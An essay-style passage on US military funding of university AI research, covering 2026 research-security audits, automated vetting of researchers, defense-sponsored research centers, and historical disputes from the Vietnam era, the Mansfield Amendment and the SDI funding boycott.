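
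This is especially awkward for AI safety. Some researchers think it is important that American and Chinese scientists share methods for preventing accidents, because a dangerous system could come from either country. Taking DoD money makes much of this contact riskier, though not all of it is forbidden.

### The audits of 2026

On August 17, 2026, the DoD ordered thirty American universities to audit their ties to listed institutions and to organizations it associated with "rebranded Confucius Institutes", successors to a Chinese government program of language and culture centers. The universities, which included MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, had until August 31 to report. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*, officials said the universities had to complete the audits to remain eligible for federal research funding,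 and that their plans had to include ending problematic partnerships.

The DoD announced the results on October 19. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* that the audits had led to more than eighty "termination-related actions" and that all thirty universities had dealt with the relationships they identified. Some of the terminations were precautionary and involved organizations that weren't on the list. The DoD praised seven universities for doing more than it required. It did not announce that any university would lose funding, but it suggested that it might order more audits.

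It is hard to tell how much research this stopped. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) treated the 80 actions as agreements, but "termination-related actions" is a looser phrase. The total averages fewer than three actions per university. The DoD's announcement, as Harper described it, did not separate research projects from student exchanges or dormant agreements.

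The audits went further than the funding ban, which concerns research the DoD pays for. The DoD also asked about universities' academic and financial ties, and it used the prospect of future funding to put pressure on relationships that the ban alone would probably not have reached. As a result, a researcher who has never taken defense money could lose a foreign partner because their university depends on it.

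Higher education groups opposed the audits. According to Mondaq's analysis, the American Council on Education, a national association of colleges and universities, complained that the DoD's announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), the Association of American Universities (AAU) supports research security in general but argues against new rules that would be duplicative or counterproductive. It lists many laws it has supported and measures its members have taken. The list is long enough to make the complaint about duplication credible, though it doesn't show that the existing rules work.

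### Automated vetting

The best evidence that they did not work well comes from a May 2025 report by the DoD's inspector general. The report found that the DoD had two people to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards, according to Military Times. About 80% of the Air Force transactions sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. DARPA and the Air Force also admitted skipping a required annual check for researchers' involvement in banned foreign talent programs, which recruit scientists on behalf of foreign governments.

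In January 2026 the DoD ordered its offices to find automated tools for vetting researchers and monitoring them continuously. It also set up a shared repository of risk reviews, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Every year, officials must now spot-check all fundamental research awards that have special security measures and at least 25% of the others, according to the American Institute of Physics news bulletin *The Week of Jan 12*. If most of the 27,000 awards are for fundamental research, that comes to more than 6,000 checks a year, which is too many for two people to do by hand.

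Universities worry about what the software will flag. Toby Smith of the AAU told Military Times that tools trained on publication and affiliation records could repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative. In that program, prosecutors in the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. Smith said investigators had treated co-authorship as proof of direct contact and old affiliations as current ones.

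A House committee used AI tools for a report that accused the DoD of subsidizing 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. According to Military Times, the report listed one paper as DoD-funded when it only referred to DoD-funded work. It also listed a Chinese laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors. We can't infer from two errors how many of the 1,400 papers the report got wrong, but a single error of this kind could delay or prevent a researcher's award.

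The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, objected that the DoD had not explained what data the tools would use or asked for the community's views. The DoD replied that it does not disclose its criteria for threat assessments and that the tools would assist human reviewers. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that vets people for security clearances, also supported automation with human review, because software can sort through large amounts of data while analysts judge intent. *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also identified a risk of unfair treatment and urged agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination.

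Foreign agents could adapt to published criteria, so keeping the criteria secret makes them easier to catch, but it also makes it harder for an honest researcher to correct a mistake. The burden will probably fall most heavily on researchers with Chinese names, degrees or co-authors, a group that includes many AI researchers.

Researchers who refuse defense money would still face some of these conditions. NSF and the other main civilian science agencies also require researchers to disclose foreign support, and NSF has begun its own security reviews. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would bar any federally funded research collaboration with institutions on the government's restricted lists. If Congress adopted it, NSF-funded researchers would face much the same limits on partners as DoD-funded researchers.

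### One project under three agreements

Suppose a professor wants to find out which internal features make an image model mistake one kind of vehicle for another. She has a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen, and she wants to write the paper with a friend at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Her method and experiments would be the same whoever funded the work.

| | 6.1 grant to the university | 6.2 contract, work on campus | University subcontract under a company's 6.3 program |
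| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the student join? | Normally yes | Normally yes, if the work is fundamental | Only if export rules and the subcontract allow it |
| Can the friend in Shanghai join? | No, without a waiver | No, without a waiver | Almost certainly not |
| Who must approve the paper? | Nobody at the DoD | Nobody, with a written determination; otherwise the contracting officer | The contracting officer, with the request going through the company |
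| What can the DoD withhold? | Results it classifies | The same, with a determination; otherwise anything not already public | Anything about the contract not already public |

The grant is the simplest case. The DoD reviews the project for foreign influence before making the award, and the professor has to disclose her affiliations and other funding. After that, she and her student can post the paper and the code when they like. She can also withhold a finding she considers dangerous, because she is allowed but not required to publish. The DoD may still learn of it through her progress reports.

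Under the 6.2 contract, she should have the same freedom if the contracting officer puts the determination in writing. Otherwise, she must ask permission at least ten business days before she shares anything, and the university can no longer be sure that its export exemption covers the student.

The subcontract puts a company between the professor and the DoD. The company must pass the disclosure clause on to her university, and her requests to publish go through the company to the contracting officer. The company may also add its own restrictions, for example to protect its designs or to limit the project to US citizens. If it gives her the prototype's real sensor data, that data may be CUI.

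Yet even this project can be as open as the grant. Under the 2010 memo, the company and the university can define her part as fundamental research, and if the DoD certifies this, restrictions on the main contract must not pass down to her. The table's middle column then applies to her, including the ban on working with the friend in Shanghai. But the company and a DoD contracting office must both cooperate before the work starts, and neither has much reason to act quickly.

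### Category or agreement?

Whether defense research is presumed open depends on its budget category. Basic research and applied research on campus are supposed to be open, and the DoD needs an exceptional reason to restrict them. Advanced technology development has no such protection, so a university has to negotiate for openness.

The individual agreement sets most of the conditions a researcher will notice, such as whether someone must approve papers, whether the project involves CUI, and whether foreign colleagues can take part. For example, DARPA calls AI Forge projects fundamental research but expected to limit key personnel to U.S. citizens and permanent residents. The fundamental research category doesn't require that limit, and the 2010 memo treats such limits as rare exceptions.

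Congress imposed the ban on listed partners for DoD-funded fundamental research at universities, so it applies even to a 6.1 grant with no publication restrictions, and a university can't negotiate it away. A researcher who mainly wants to publish freely can often get good terms from the DoD, but one whose work depends on colleagues at a listed institution will need other funding for that work.

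## What changes when the work is done at a defense-sponsored research center?

Researchers usually can't test the military's own AI systems on its own data from an ordinary campus laboratory. The DoD gives some of this work to research centers that it supports for decades at a time. These are either university-affiliated research centers (UARCs) or federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Universities run all of the UARCs and some of the FFRDCs.

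### UARCs and FFRDCs

Both kinds have roots in the Second World War, when the US government needed scientists and found it hard to recruit them as civil servants. It paid outside organizations, which could set their own salaries and hire more freely, to run laboratories. The government still uses the arrangement for much the same reason. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 FFRDCs and 15 UARCs. The DoD sponsors ten of the FFRDCs and all of the UARCs.

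A sponsor can give a center work without inviting other bids. The law permits this to preserve essential research capabilities, since a team that took decades to build could break up after losing one competition. An FFRDC's contract runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly, with a review before each renewal. One Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. UARCs also undergo a review every five years.

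In return for this security, the centers accept limits on their other work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives FFRDCs more access to government and supplier data than normal contractors, including sensitive and proprietary data. FFRDCs may not use this access to compete with the private sector, because a company would be reluctant to share its designs with a laboratory that might later bid against it. UARCs are less restricted, and according to the Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), they may usually compete for science and technology work, but generally not for development or production contracts that draw on expertise the DoD paid them to build.

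Conflict-of-interest rules serve a similar purpose. Suppose a center tests language models for the Navy, and one of its scientists consults for a company that makes one of the models. Even if the scientist is fair, the other companies would have good reason to doubt the results. UARCs must therefore have policies that cover both the center's business ties and its employees' private interests. DFARS's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* bars DoD funding for an FFRDC if one of its board members also sits on the board of a for-profit DoD contractor, unless the DoD has approved the center's policy on such conflicts.

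| | FFRDC | UARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | A university, another nonprofit or a company | A university |
| Must education be part of its mission? | No | Yes |
| May it compete for other work? | Not against the private sector for federal research contracts | Usually for research, generally not for development or production |
| Where the rules come from | Federal procurement regulations | DoD policy and the center's contract |

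The two types of center may differ less in how closely sponsors supervise them. Gallo cites a 2018 finding by Congress's audit office that an FFRDC's sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, while oversight of UARCs is less direct. But the DoD states on its web page about the centers that UARC sponsors approve all work too, so a researcher may not have more freedom at a UARC.

### Three centers with AI assurance work

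The Navy sponsors Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, a university affiliated research center (UARC) founded in 1942. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, founded in 1984. Both are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). These details come from the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*.

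All three are very large by the standards of academic AI. The Software Engineering Institute's contract averages about $540 million a year. Federal agencies committed between $355,000 and $963 million to individual UARCs in fiscal 2023, according to Gallo. The top figure is most likely for the Applied Physics Laboratory, whose full budget is probably larger because agencies' commitments tend to understate what universities spend. Lincoln Laboratory's budget is probably also around $1 billion a year.

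The Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute helped test Trojan detectors in IARPA's TrojAI program. This work suits them because an agency that pays several teams to build detectors needs someone else to judge the results. Lincoln Laboratory is working with MIT professors to make language models truthful and secure enough for military use.

The 2013 guide calls UARCs "independent, trusted advisors and honest brokers, answerable only to their DoD customers". This means independence from the companies whose products a center might test, but not from the DoD. Such independence is valuable when the DoD is deciding whether to buy a model.

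In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 civilian employees to 30 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office to get an independent view of how weapons perform. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs two of the DoD's FFRDCs and had done technical analysis for the office, lost all of that work. The institute's president told staff that it could not sustain its current size, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Hegseth called much of the office's work redundant, so the cuts don't show that he was punishing anyone for an unwelcome finding. But researchers who test AI at such a center also depend on a customer that can stop paying for tests.

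### How universities keep restricted work apart

Universities want to publish research, but some sponsors want to keep it secret. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars academic departments from doing restricted research, which it defines as all classified work plus anything that requires a publication delay of more than six months. The policy allows such research in "semi-autonomous" units and names two, the Software Engineering Institute and the Mellon Institute.

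A professor can still take part by consulting for the institute or taking formal leave from her department to work there, but the university won't consider restricted work in promotion or reappointment decisions until she is free to publish it. Students can't use it for academic credit before then either, and someone must tell them so in writing before they start. The university also can't require such work for admission or financial aid.

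Under the policy, classified research is expected to remain a small fraction of each semi-autonomous unit's work, but there is no firm limit. The University Research Council, a body of faculty and administrators, reviews a list of all restricted contracts every year, with their sponsors and amounts, and reports to the faculty and student senates. These reports give people on campus some way to check whether the fraction is still small.

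The definition covers secrecy and delay but not other restrictions. A project that excluded foreign students but published its results promptly would not count as restricted. So this policy alone would not stop an academic department from hosting a project with AI Forge's limits on key personnel.

Other universities put less weight on where the work takes place and allow exceptions case by case. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* says the university will typically decline agreements that restrict publication. It may accept one if, for example, the restricted results are only a small part of the project and the research has academic merit. The Diamondback reported that the University of Maryland's senate voted 98 to 14 to develop procedures for people who want to do restricted research. The university hosts a UARC for intelligence and security, and Maryland's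 university system already allowed exceptions in extreme cases. Such policies are more flexible than Carnegie Mellon's, but they can bring secrecy into ordinary departments.

### Air Force staff in MIT research teams

The Air Force and MIT AI Accelerator joins MIT's campus and its defense laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory. Since 2019 it has started more than twenty projects involving over 150 faculty, researchers and students from both. Most projects have an MIT professor as principal investigator and a separate lead from Lincoln. Every team also includes Air Force personnel, who link it to the rest of the DoD. The money comes through a cooperative agreement rather than a grant.

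The team behind one project, "Truthful and Secure Multimodal Agents", wants language models that don't invent facts, can't leak sensitive information, and can handle the kinds of data the military uses. It is building a large set of questions about maps to measure how well models read them, and extending a method called SecureLLM to protect sensitive information. The team plans to share its techniques with academic and commercial users, so civilians could also benefit.

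The project's purpose is explicitly military. According to the project description, these weaknesses will limit the DoD's use of language models for as long as they last, and the research is a way to remove the "roadblocks". Someone who thinks the armed forces should wait until models are reliable could support the project, but anyone who hopes that unreliability will keep the armed forces from using models at all would be working against their own aim by supporting it.

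Other projects are further from safety research. One develops AI to interpret satellite and sensor imagery for intelligence and surveillance, and it has the same Air Force liaison as the project on truthful models. The liaison knows what both teams can do and what the Air Force wants, so results can more easily reach a military user, even if the two projects share no code. A campus grant usually creates a much weaker connection, through occasional progress reports.

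### What the separation protects

Defenders of the centers argue that some research has to use secret data, and that a separate laboratory is the best place for it. Departments stay open to foreign students and visitors, doctoral students can publish their theses, and faculty who object to military work can avoid it. The military also gets technical advice from people who have seen the real systems and have no products to sell it.

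Critics answer that the separation protects the university's reputation without reducing its involvement in military research. Carnegie Mellon can truthfully say that its departments do no classified research, but it manages a center that receives far more DoD money than the rest of the university. MIT and Stanford went further in the Vietnam era, when they gave up the Draper Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, but MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

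The critics are right about involvement, and Carnegie Mellon doesn't really claim otherwise in its policy. It justifies the separation by the need for open communication on campus, without judging weapons or war. A department could take on an unclassified missile guidance project that met the publication rules, but not a classified project to protect hospitals from cyberattack. The separation is a good answer to people who object to secrecy, but for those who object to helping the military, it mostly changes where the work is done.

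The help can also reach the battlefield quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon reviewed its research system of almost ninety laboratories and centers and found that it was delivering capabilities for use in operations, most recently the campaign against Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. DefenseScoop doesn't name the capabilities or the centers that supplied them, so they may have had nothing to do with AI. Still, anyone joining a center should assume that the DoD means to use their work.

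### Moving from a campus grant to a center

On a campus grant, the professor who studies why image models misidentify vehicles would probably use public images and a model that anyone can download. At a center, she might get the model the DoD plans to use, along with its sensor data and records of past mistakes. She could then find a dangerous failure that public data would never reveal, and tell the people who can fix it.

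A researcher at a center might also influence what the DoD buys. UARC staff help draft policies and the work descriptions in contracts, and they advise the boards that choose contractors. An assurance researcher there could argue for a test that every AI system must pass before the military buys it. Academic papers seldom have so direct an effect. This influence may be the best reason to join a center for someone who believes the armed forces will adopt AI anyway.

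A researcher would lose much of her freedom to choose problems. A DoD office typically gives a UARC orders that specify the work, the product and the schedule, and the tasks must fit the center's approved areas of expertise. At FFRDCs, basic research fell from 38% of federally funded research in fiscal 2007 to 21% in fiscal 2024 across all federal sponsors, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%, Gallo reports. The Department of War is also launching a limited pilot of new performance measures for laboratories and centers, based partly on "mission-relevant results". A researcher who wants to spend five years studying how neural networks represent concepts will find that easier to justify in a university department.

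Publishing would also be harder, though still quite possible. Software Engineering Institute staff publish dozens of papers in academic journals, according to the institute's *Work with Us*. But the DoD's presumption that applied research on campus is open may not cover work at a center, and results from classified data would be even harder to publish. If the professor discovers a general way to make models hide their intentions, she may not be allowed to tell other safety researchers, who may need to know about it.

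Her colleagues would also change, since work with classified information requires a security clearance, which excludes most foreign researchers. Military Times' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is 'deteriorating,' study finds* (2026) describes a clearance backlog and slow hiring across the DoD's research system. If the center tests AI companies' models, she might also have to stop consulting for those companies or sell any shares she holds in them. Many AI safety researchers have such ties.

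Whether the move makes sense depends largely on the research. Interpretability methods that work on any open model benefit little from secret data and are much less useful if other people can't check them, so a campus is usually the better place to develop them. A center may be the only place with enough access to test a particular military system properly. A Carnegie Mellon professor who wants to do both can keep her open research in the department and consult for the Software Engineering Institute, but the restricted work won't help her academic career until she can publish it.

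## What did the Vietnam-era disputes and the Mansfield Amendment change?

In the late 1960s, students and professors who opposed the Vietnam War tried to get military research off American campuses. In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the research that the Department of Defense could pay for. The protests mostly moved weapons research out of universities without stopping it. The amendment ended little research directly, but some historians and AI researchers blame it for making military funding of AI less open-ended.

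### MIT and its two laboratories

On March 4, 1969, some researchers and students at MIT stopped work for a day to protest the government's misuse of science. Their main target was Sentinel, a planned defense against nuclear missiles, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T*. Physics graduate students had started the plan by approaching sympathetic professors, according to a course guide from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), but the two groups later organized separately. The students wanted a research strike, while the professors, who founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection. A book review on Bunk, a history website, argues that this made the strike much weaker.

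The dispute then moved to MIT's two defense laboratories, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory. Together they accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *Universities*. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, had designed a guidance system for the Navy's Poseidon missile, which carried several warheads. Radical students wanted MIT to give up all research aimed at killing people. Moderates objected to the secrecy and complained that the laboratories drew talent away from problems such as housing and pollution.

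MIT appointed a 22-member panel, known as the Pounds panel after its chairman, William Pounds. The panel recommended keeping both laboratories but gradually shifting them toward domestic and social problems. Draper retired that October, after MIT's governing board decided to refuse weapons contracts. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) that he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems but expected the lack of civilian funding to drive some researchers away.

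The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that more than 95% of the faculty then voted to keep both laboratories provisionally. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, shared Draper's worry about money and warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely if it couldn't find enough for civilian work. Radicals doubted that MIT meant to convert the laboratories. According to Sternhell (1969), in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, they obtained a private memo to Johnson from the Instrumentation Laboratory's new director and claimed it proved that the plan was a fraud, which the director denied.

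In 1970, about a year after the panel recommended converting the Instrumentation Laboratory, MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory. The laboratory took Draper's name and became independent in the early 1970s, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

### Stanford and its research institute

At Stanford, protesters focused on classified research and on the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization the university set up in 1946. The historian Stuart Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, traces the dispute to 1966, when Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had spent eight years running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance. Supporters of classified contracts argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do secret work. A faculty subcommittee studied the matter for a year and largely endorsed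 the existing policy.

SRI was a bigger military contractor than the university. It got about 64% of its 1965 revenue from military contracts, and its projects included research on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand. In April 1969 a coalition of antiwar groups demanded that both institutions end classified research and all research on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, classified or not.

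On April 9 protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of Stanford's classified work took place. They used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of the research done there. They held the building for nine days, until the university's president threatened to suspend them. On April 24 the academic senate adopted guidelines that effectively banned classified research from campus.

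SRI's future was harder to settle. Most members of a student-faculty committee wanted Stanford to sell SRI to itself, with binding limits on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" work. Some thought such limits too vague to enforce and preferred to sell it for the best price. A radical minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI, take control of it and redirect its research. On May 13 the trustees chose to separate from SRI without restrictions, arguing that special limits would cripple it.

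Under the terms of January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, annual payments would take 43 years to reach that maximum. The protesters lost more in the sale than the university did, because Stanford could have forbidden chemical weapons research at SRI while it owned the institute, but not afterward.

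### Did the weapons work stop?

Most of the military work moved elsewhere. Wiltshire reports in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that in 1980 nuclear guidance systems still dominated Draper's priorities and the laboratory kept many links with MIT. MIT no longer managed the work, but the Navy and the Air Force could still get it from much the same organization.

At Stanford, one of the electronics laboratories closed. Leslie reports that 25 of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others went into business for themselves. The electronics laboratories had held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new guidelines. Some of this work may have ended, but the largest identifiable part moved to SRI, a couple of miles away.

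How much the protests achieved therefore depends on what the protesters wanted. Those who objected to secrecy on campus won at Stanford, because students and professors no longer worked alongside projects they couldn't ask about, but those who wanted less weapons research got very little. Selling a laboratory is an attractive compromise for a university because it ends the school's responsibility without requiring anyone to find civilian work for hundreds of weapons engineers.

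Some Stanford graduate students then turned to the unclassified research that remained. They examined about a hundred DoD contracts and found that professors emphasized broad scientific questions, while DoD officials emphasized the military uses of the same projects. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". Congress would soon make the legality of DoD research depend on this kind of judgment.

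### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought universities had come to depend too much on the DoD for basic research. He wanted civilian agencies, above all the NSF, to take over research that had no clear military use. His amendment, section 203 of the defense procurement authorization act for fiscal 1970, barred the DoD from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

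The DoD reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434 of them, according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report that Mansfield requested.

| | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
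| ARPA (now DARPA) | about 400 | 0 |

Some of the disqualified projects had little to do with combat. The Navy ended fourteen years of funding for research on preventing tooth decay through diet because it decided that most sailors didn't serve long enough for it to matter. The Air Force dropped a study of migrating swans that was meant to reduce collisions with aircraft, as well as 26 of the 27 projects in its nuclear physics program. The Army stopped funding several projects in pure mathematics.

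The immediate savings were small. Only 220 of the disqualified projects had money for fiscal 1970, and their $8.8 million was about 2% of the DoD's basic research funds. The DoD had already committed most of that money or was spending it in its own laboratories, so it canceled just $2.2 million. The long-term loss was probably much larger, because many of these projects had received support for a decade or more and their researchers would have expected it to continue.

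The DoD did not define a "direct and apparent relationship", and reviewers disagreed widely about what it meant. Army headquarters reinstated half of the 28 funded projects that its Durham office had rejected. In one group of 200 Navy physics projects, the initial reviewers disqualified five, but the final number disqualified was 47. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant to a military mission.

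Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of ARPA's computing office, makes the broader objection that research directed at an application is no longer basic research. This is a fair criticism of section 203 as Congress first wrote it. But the DoD can avoid the problem by asking only for a general connection to national security, as its current definition of basic research does.

Congress relaxed the Mansfield Amendment's test within a year. Its next authorization act required only a potential relationship to a military function, as judged by the secretary of defense. The strict test therefore applied for about one budget year, although the habit of justifying research by its military relevance may have lasted longer.

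### What happened to AI

The usual account of the amendment's effect on AI centers on ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). In the 1960s IPTO gave large sums, with very little supervision, to a few university laboratories. Around a third of the $2.3 million a year it spent on Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, went to AI research with few specific objectives. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the amendment and the mood behind it shortened the time horizons of government research. One program manager remembered "tremendous pressure to produce stuff that looked like it had a short applications horizon".

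At first, all of IPTO's computing research was in the basic research category (6.1), but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was in 6.2, then called exploratory development. That category also accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. The DoD's total funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975.

Yet the leading AI laboratories kept most of their money. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but ARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers outside those laboratories may hardly have noticed. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh shows that membership of the main American AI society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. He agrees that ARPA's money came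 with more conditions, though he dates the Mansfield Amendment to 1973, when Congress passed it in 1969. Membership is a weak measure of funding, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the field.

The amendment is also only one of several plausible reasons for the new conditions. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, and had tried to turn the agency toward defense before section 203 existed. He said the law mainly repeated criteria ARPA already used, and added the duty to record each project's relevance in writing. He had an interest in telling Congress that ARPA was already doing what Congress wanted, but his account, if true, would help explain why ARPA disqualified no projects.

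A more skeptical explanation is that ARPA wrote better justifications. One of its projects, planned to cost $9.6 million, was to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists at two universities. In its statement of relevance, ARPA said the tools could help the military map harbors, manage spare parts and find out why a few pilots in the Korean War had shot down so many aircraft. GAO thought the project might suit NSF better. If other program managers justified their projects this way, ARPA changed its paperwork more than its research.

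Several other things were pushing ARPA toward applications at the time:

- The war squeezed the Pentagon's research budgets.
- Lawrence Roberts, who became head of IPTO in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which made it easier for officials and Congress to question the spending.
- IPTO had ideas that were ready for large trials. In 1972 much of its budget went to a supercomputer and to ARPANET, the network that led to the internet. Projects like these would have increased the applied share without any new law.
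- George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wanted useful products. Good Science Project, which studies how research organizations work, also attributes such shifts partly to individual directors' preferences.

Some of the results were disappointing too. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. A Carnegie Mellon system came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance. Some DARPA managers considered the program a failure, and the agency ended it without the planned second phase. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill harshly criticized much of AI, especially robotics. The National Research Council links the report to a shift of DARPA money away from robotics, although Saul Amarel, who later headed IPTO,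 maintained that it "didn't affect this country".

The evidence supports a modest version of the usual account. Military support for AI did become more directed, and the amendment gave officials a reason and a procedure for demanding practical applications. But the agency had probably begun to change earlier, and the sharpest pressure came under Heilmeier, years after Congress had relaxed the test. Even without the amendment, AI funding would probably not have stayed as unrestricted as it was in the 1960s.

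### Did civilian money replace it?

Several of the DoD's basic research programs in computer science moved to NSF, as Mansfield had hoped. NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 included an increase to help support good projects that the DoD and other agencies had dropped. GAO approved of this.

The DoD canceled so little in the first year that a modest increase could have covered it. Replacing the DoD's support over the following decade was a much bigger task. NSF had little experience of funding computer science on that scale. In 1967 its computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget on university computing services, leaving very little for research. It later put more into research and education, but the Nixon administration also pressed NSF to fund work on specific national problems and cut back its work on computer networks. Researchers who moved to civilian funding to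 escape official priorities could therefore still face them.

NSF mostly funded individual researchers' proposals, while ARPA paid for whole teams, expensive machines and several years of work at a time. NSF was therefore a reasonable alternative for a mathematician who had lost an Army grant, but not for an AI laboratory with dozens of staff and its own computer. The big laboratories stayed with ARPA on its new terms. It is unclear whether civilian money fully replaced the lost DoD funding, but even a full replacement would not have preserved the same kind of research.

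### Did the amendment backfire?

Mansfield wanted to reduce the military's influence over science, but he may have increased it for the scientists who kept their DoD funding. When a funder drops its least military projects and requires researchers to explain the military purpose of the rest, the remaining projects will be more military on average.

Federal AI funding in the 1980s fits this pattern. According to figures from the National Research Council, 78% of the DoD's AI funding in 1988 went to applied research, compared with 22% of the civilian agencies'. Over the previous four years, the civilian share of basic AI research had risen from 27% to 41%. But much of the DoD's applied spending came from Strategic Computing, a program DARPA announced in 1983 to develop AI for uses such as autonomous vehicles and pilot assistance. Congress had relaxed Mansfield's test in 1970, so the amendment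 can't explain much of the difference between the DoD and the civilian agencies.

In a sense, the amendment was also meant to tie DoD funding more closely to military needs. Mansfield objected to the DoD funding research on tooth decay and pure mathematics, which made whole fields depend on it, but not to its funding military research. A physicist who moved from Air Force to NSF funding became freer of military influence, even if a colleague who stayed had to write more about weapons. Whether the amendment reduced military influence on researchers more than it increased it depends on how many found civilian funding. It probably did more harm in AI than in mathematics or physics, because a few AI laboratories relied on ARPA for large sums and had no comparable alternative.

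A similar rule today would have little effect on AI Forge, which already works from a list of national security problems. It would affect the military research offices' open-ended grants more, because those grants are the hardest to justify by a direct and apparent military use.

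## What did the boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative money achieve?

Protesters in the Vietnam era mostly wanted universities or Congress to restrict military research. In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American scientists instead made a personal pledge not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The program still found plenty of researchers, but the boycott made it harder for officials to claim that scientists supported SDI.

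### A shield that had to work the first time

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan, soon nicknamed Star Wars, involved at least three layers of defense. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a panel that advised SDI on computing, weapons in orbit would have a few minutes to hit Soviet missiles while their engines burned. Each surviving missile could release about ten warheads, and probably decoys, which would coast through space for twenty to thirty minutes. Rockets on the ground might then have only forty seconds to stop the remaining warheads.

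Software would have to tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and work out which shots had hit, with little time for anyone to step in. Nobody could rehearse this, because the United States couldn't stage a full Soviet attack and the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys before a real one. The panel thought this software and the communications it relied on were the most important problem in the program.

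### The pledge

SDI began recruiting academics in 1985. James Ionson, the head of its basic science office, reportedly claimed that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous". According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, MIT's president accused SDI of using universities as political instruments and said that no research at MIT should count as an endorsement. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, thought such disclaimers were useless, because Congress would take every application for funding as a sign of scientific approval.

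In June 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a petition among the faculty. According to Physics Today, they argued that SDI depended on the participation of scientists "at all levels of research". Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar campaign, and the organizers later merged the two. Signers of the faculty version, which the American Physical Society reproduced, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting it.

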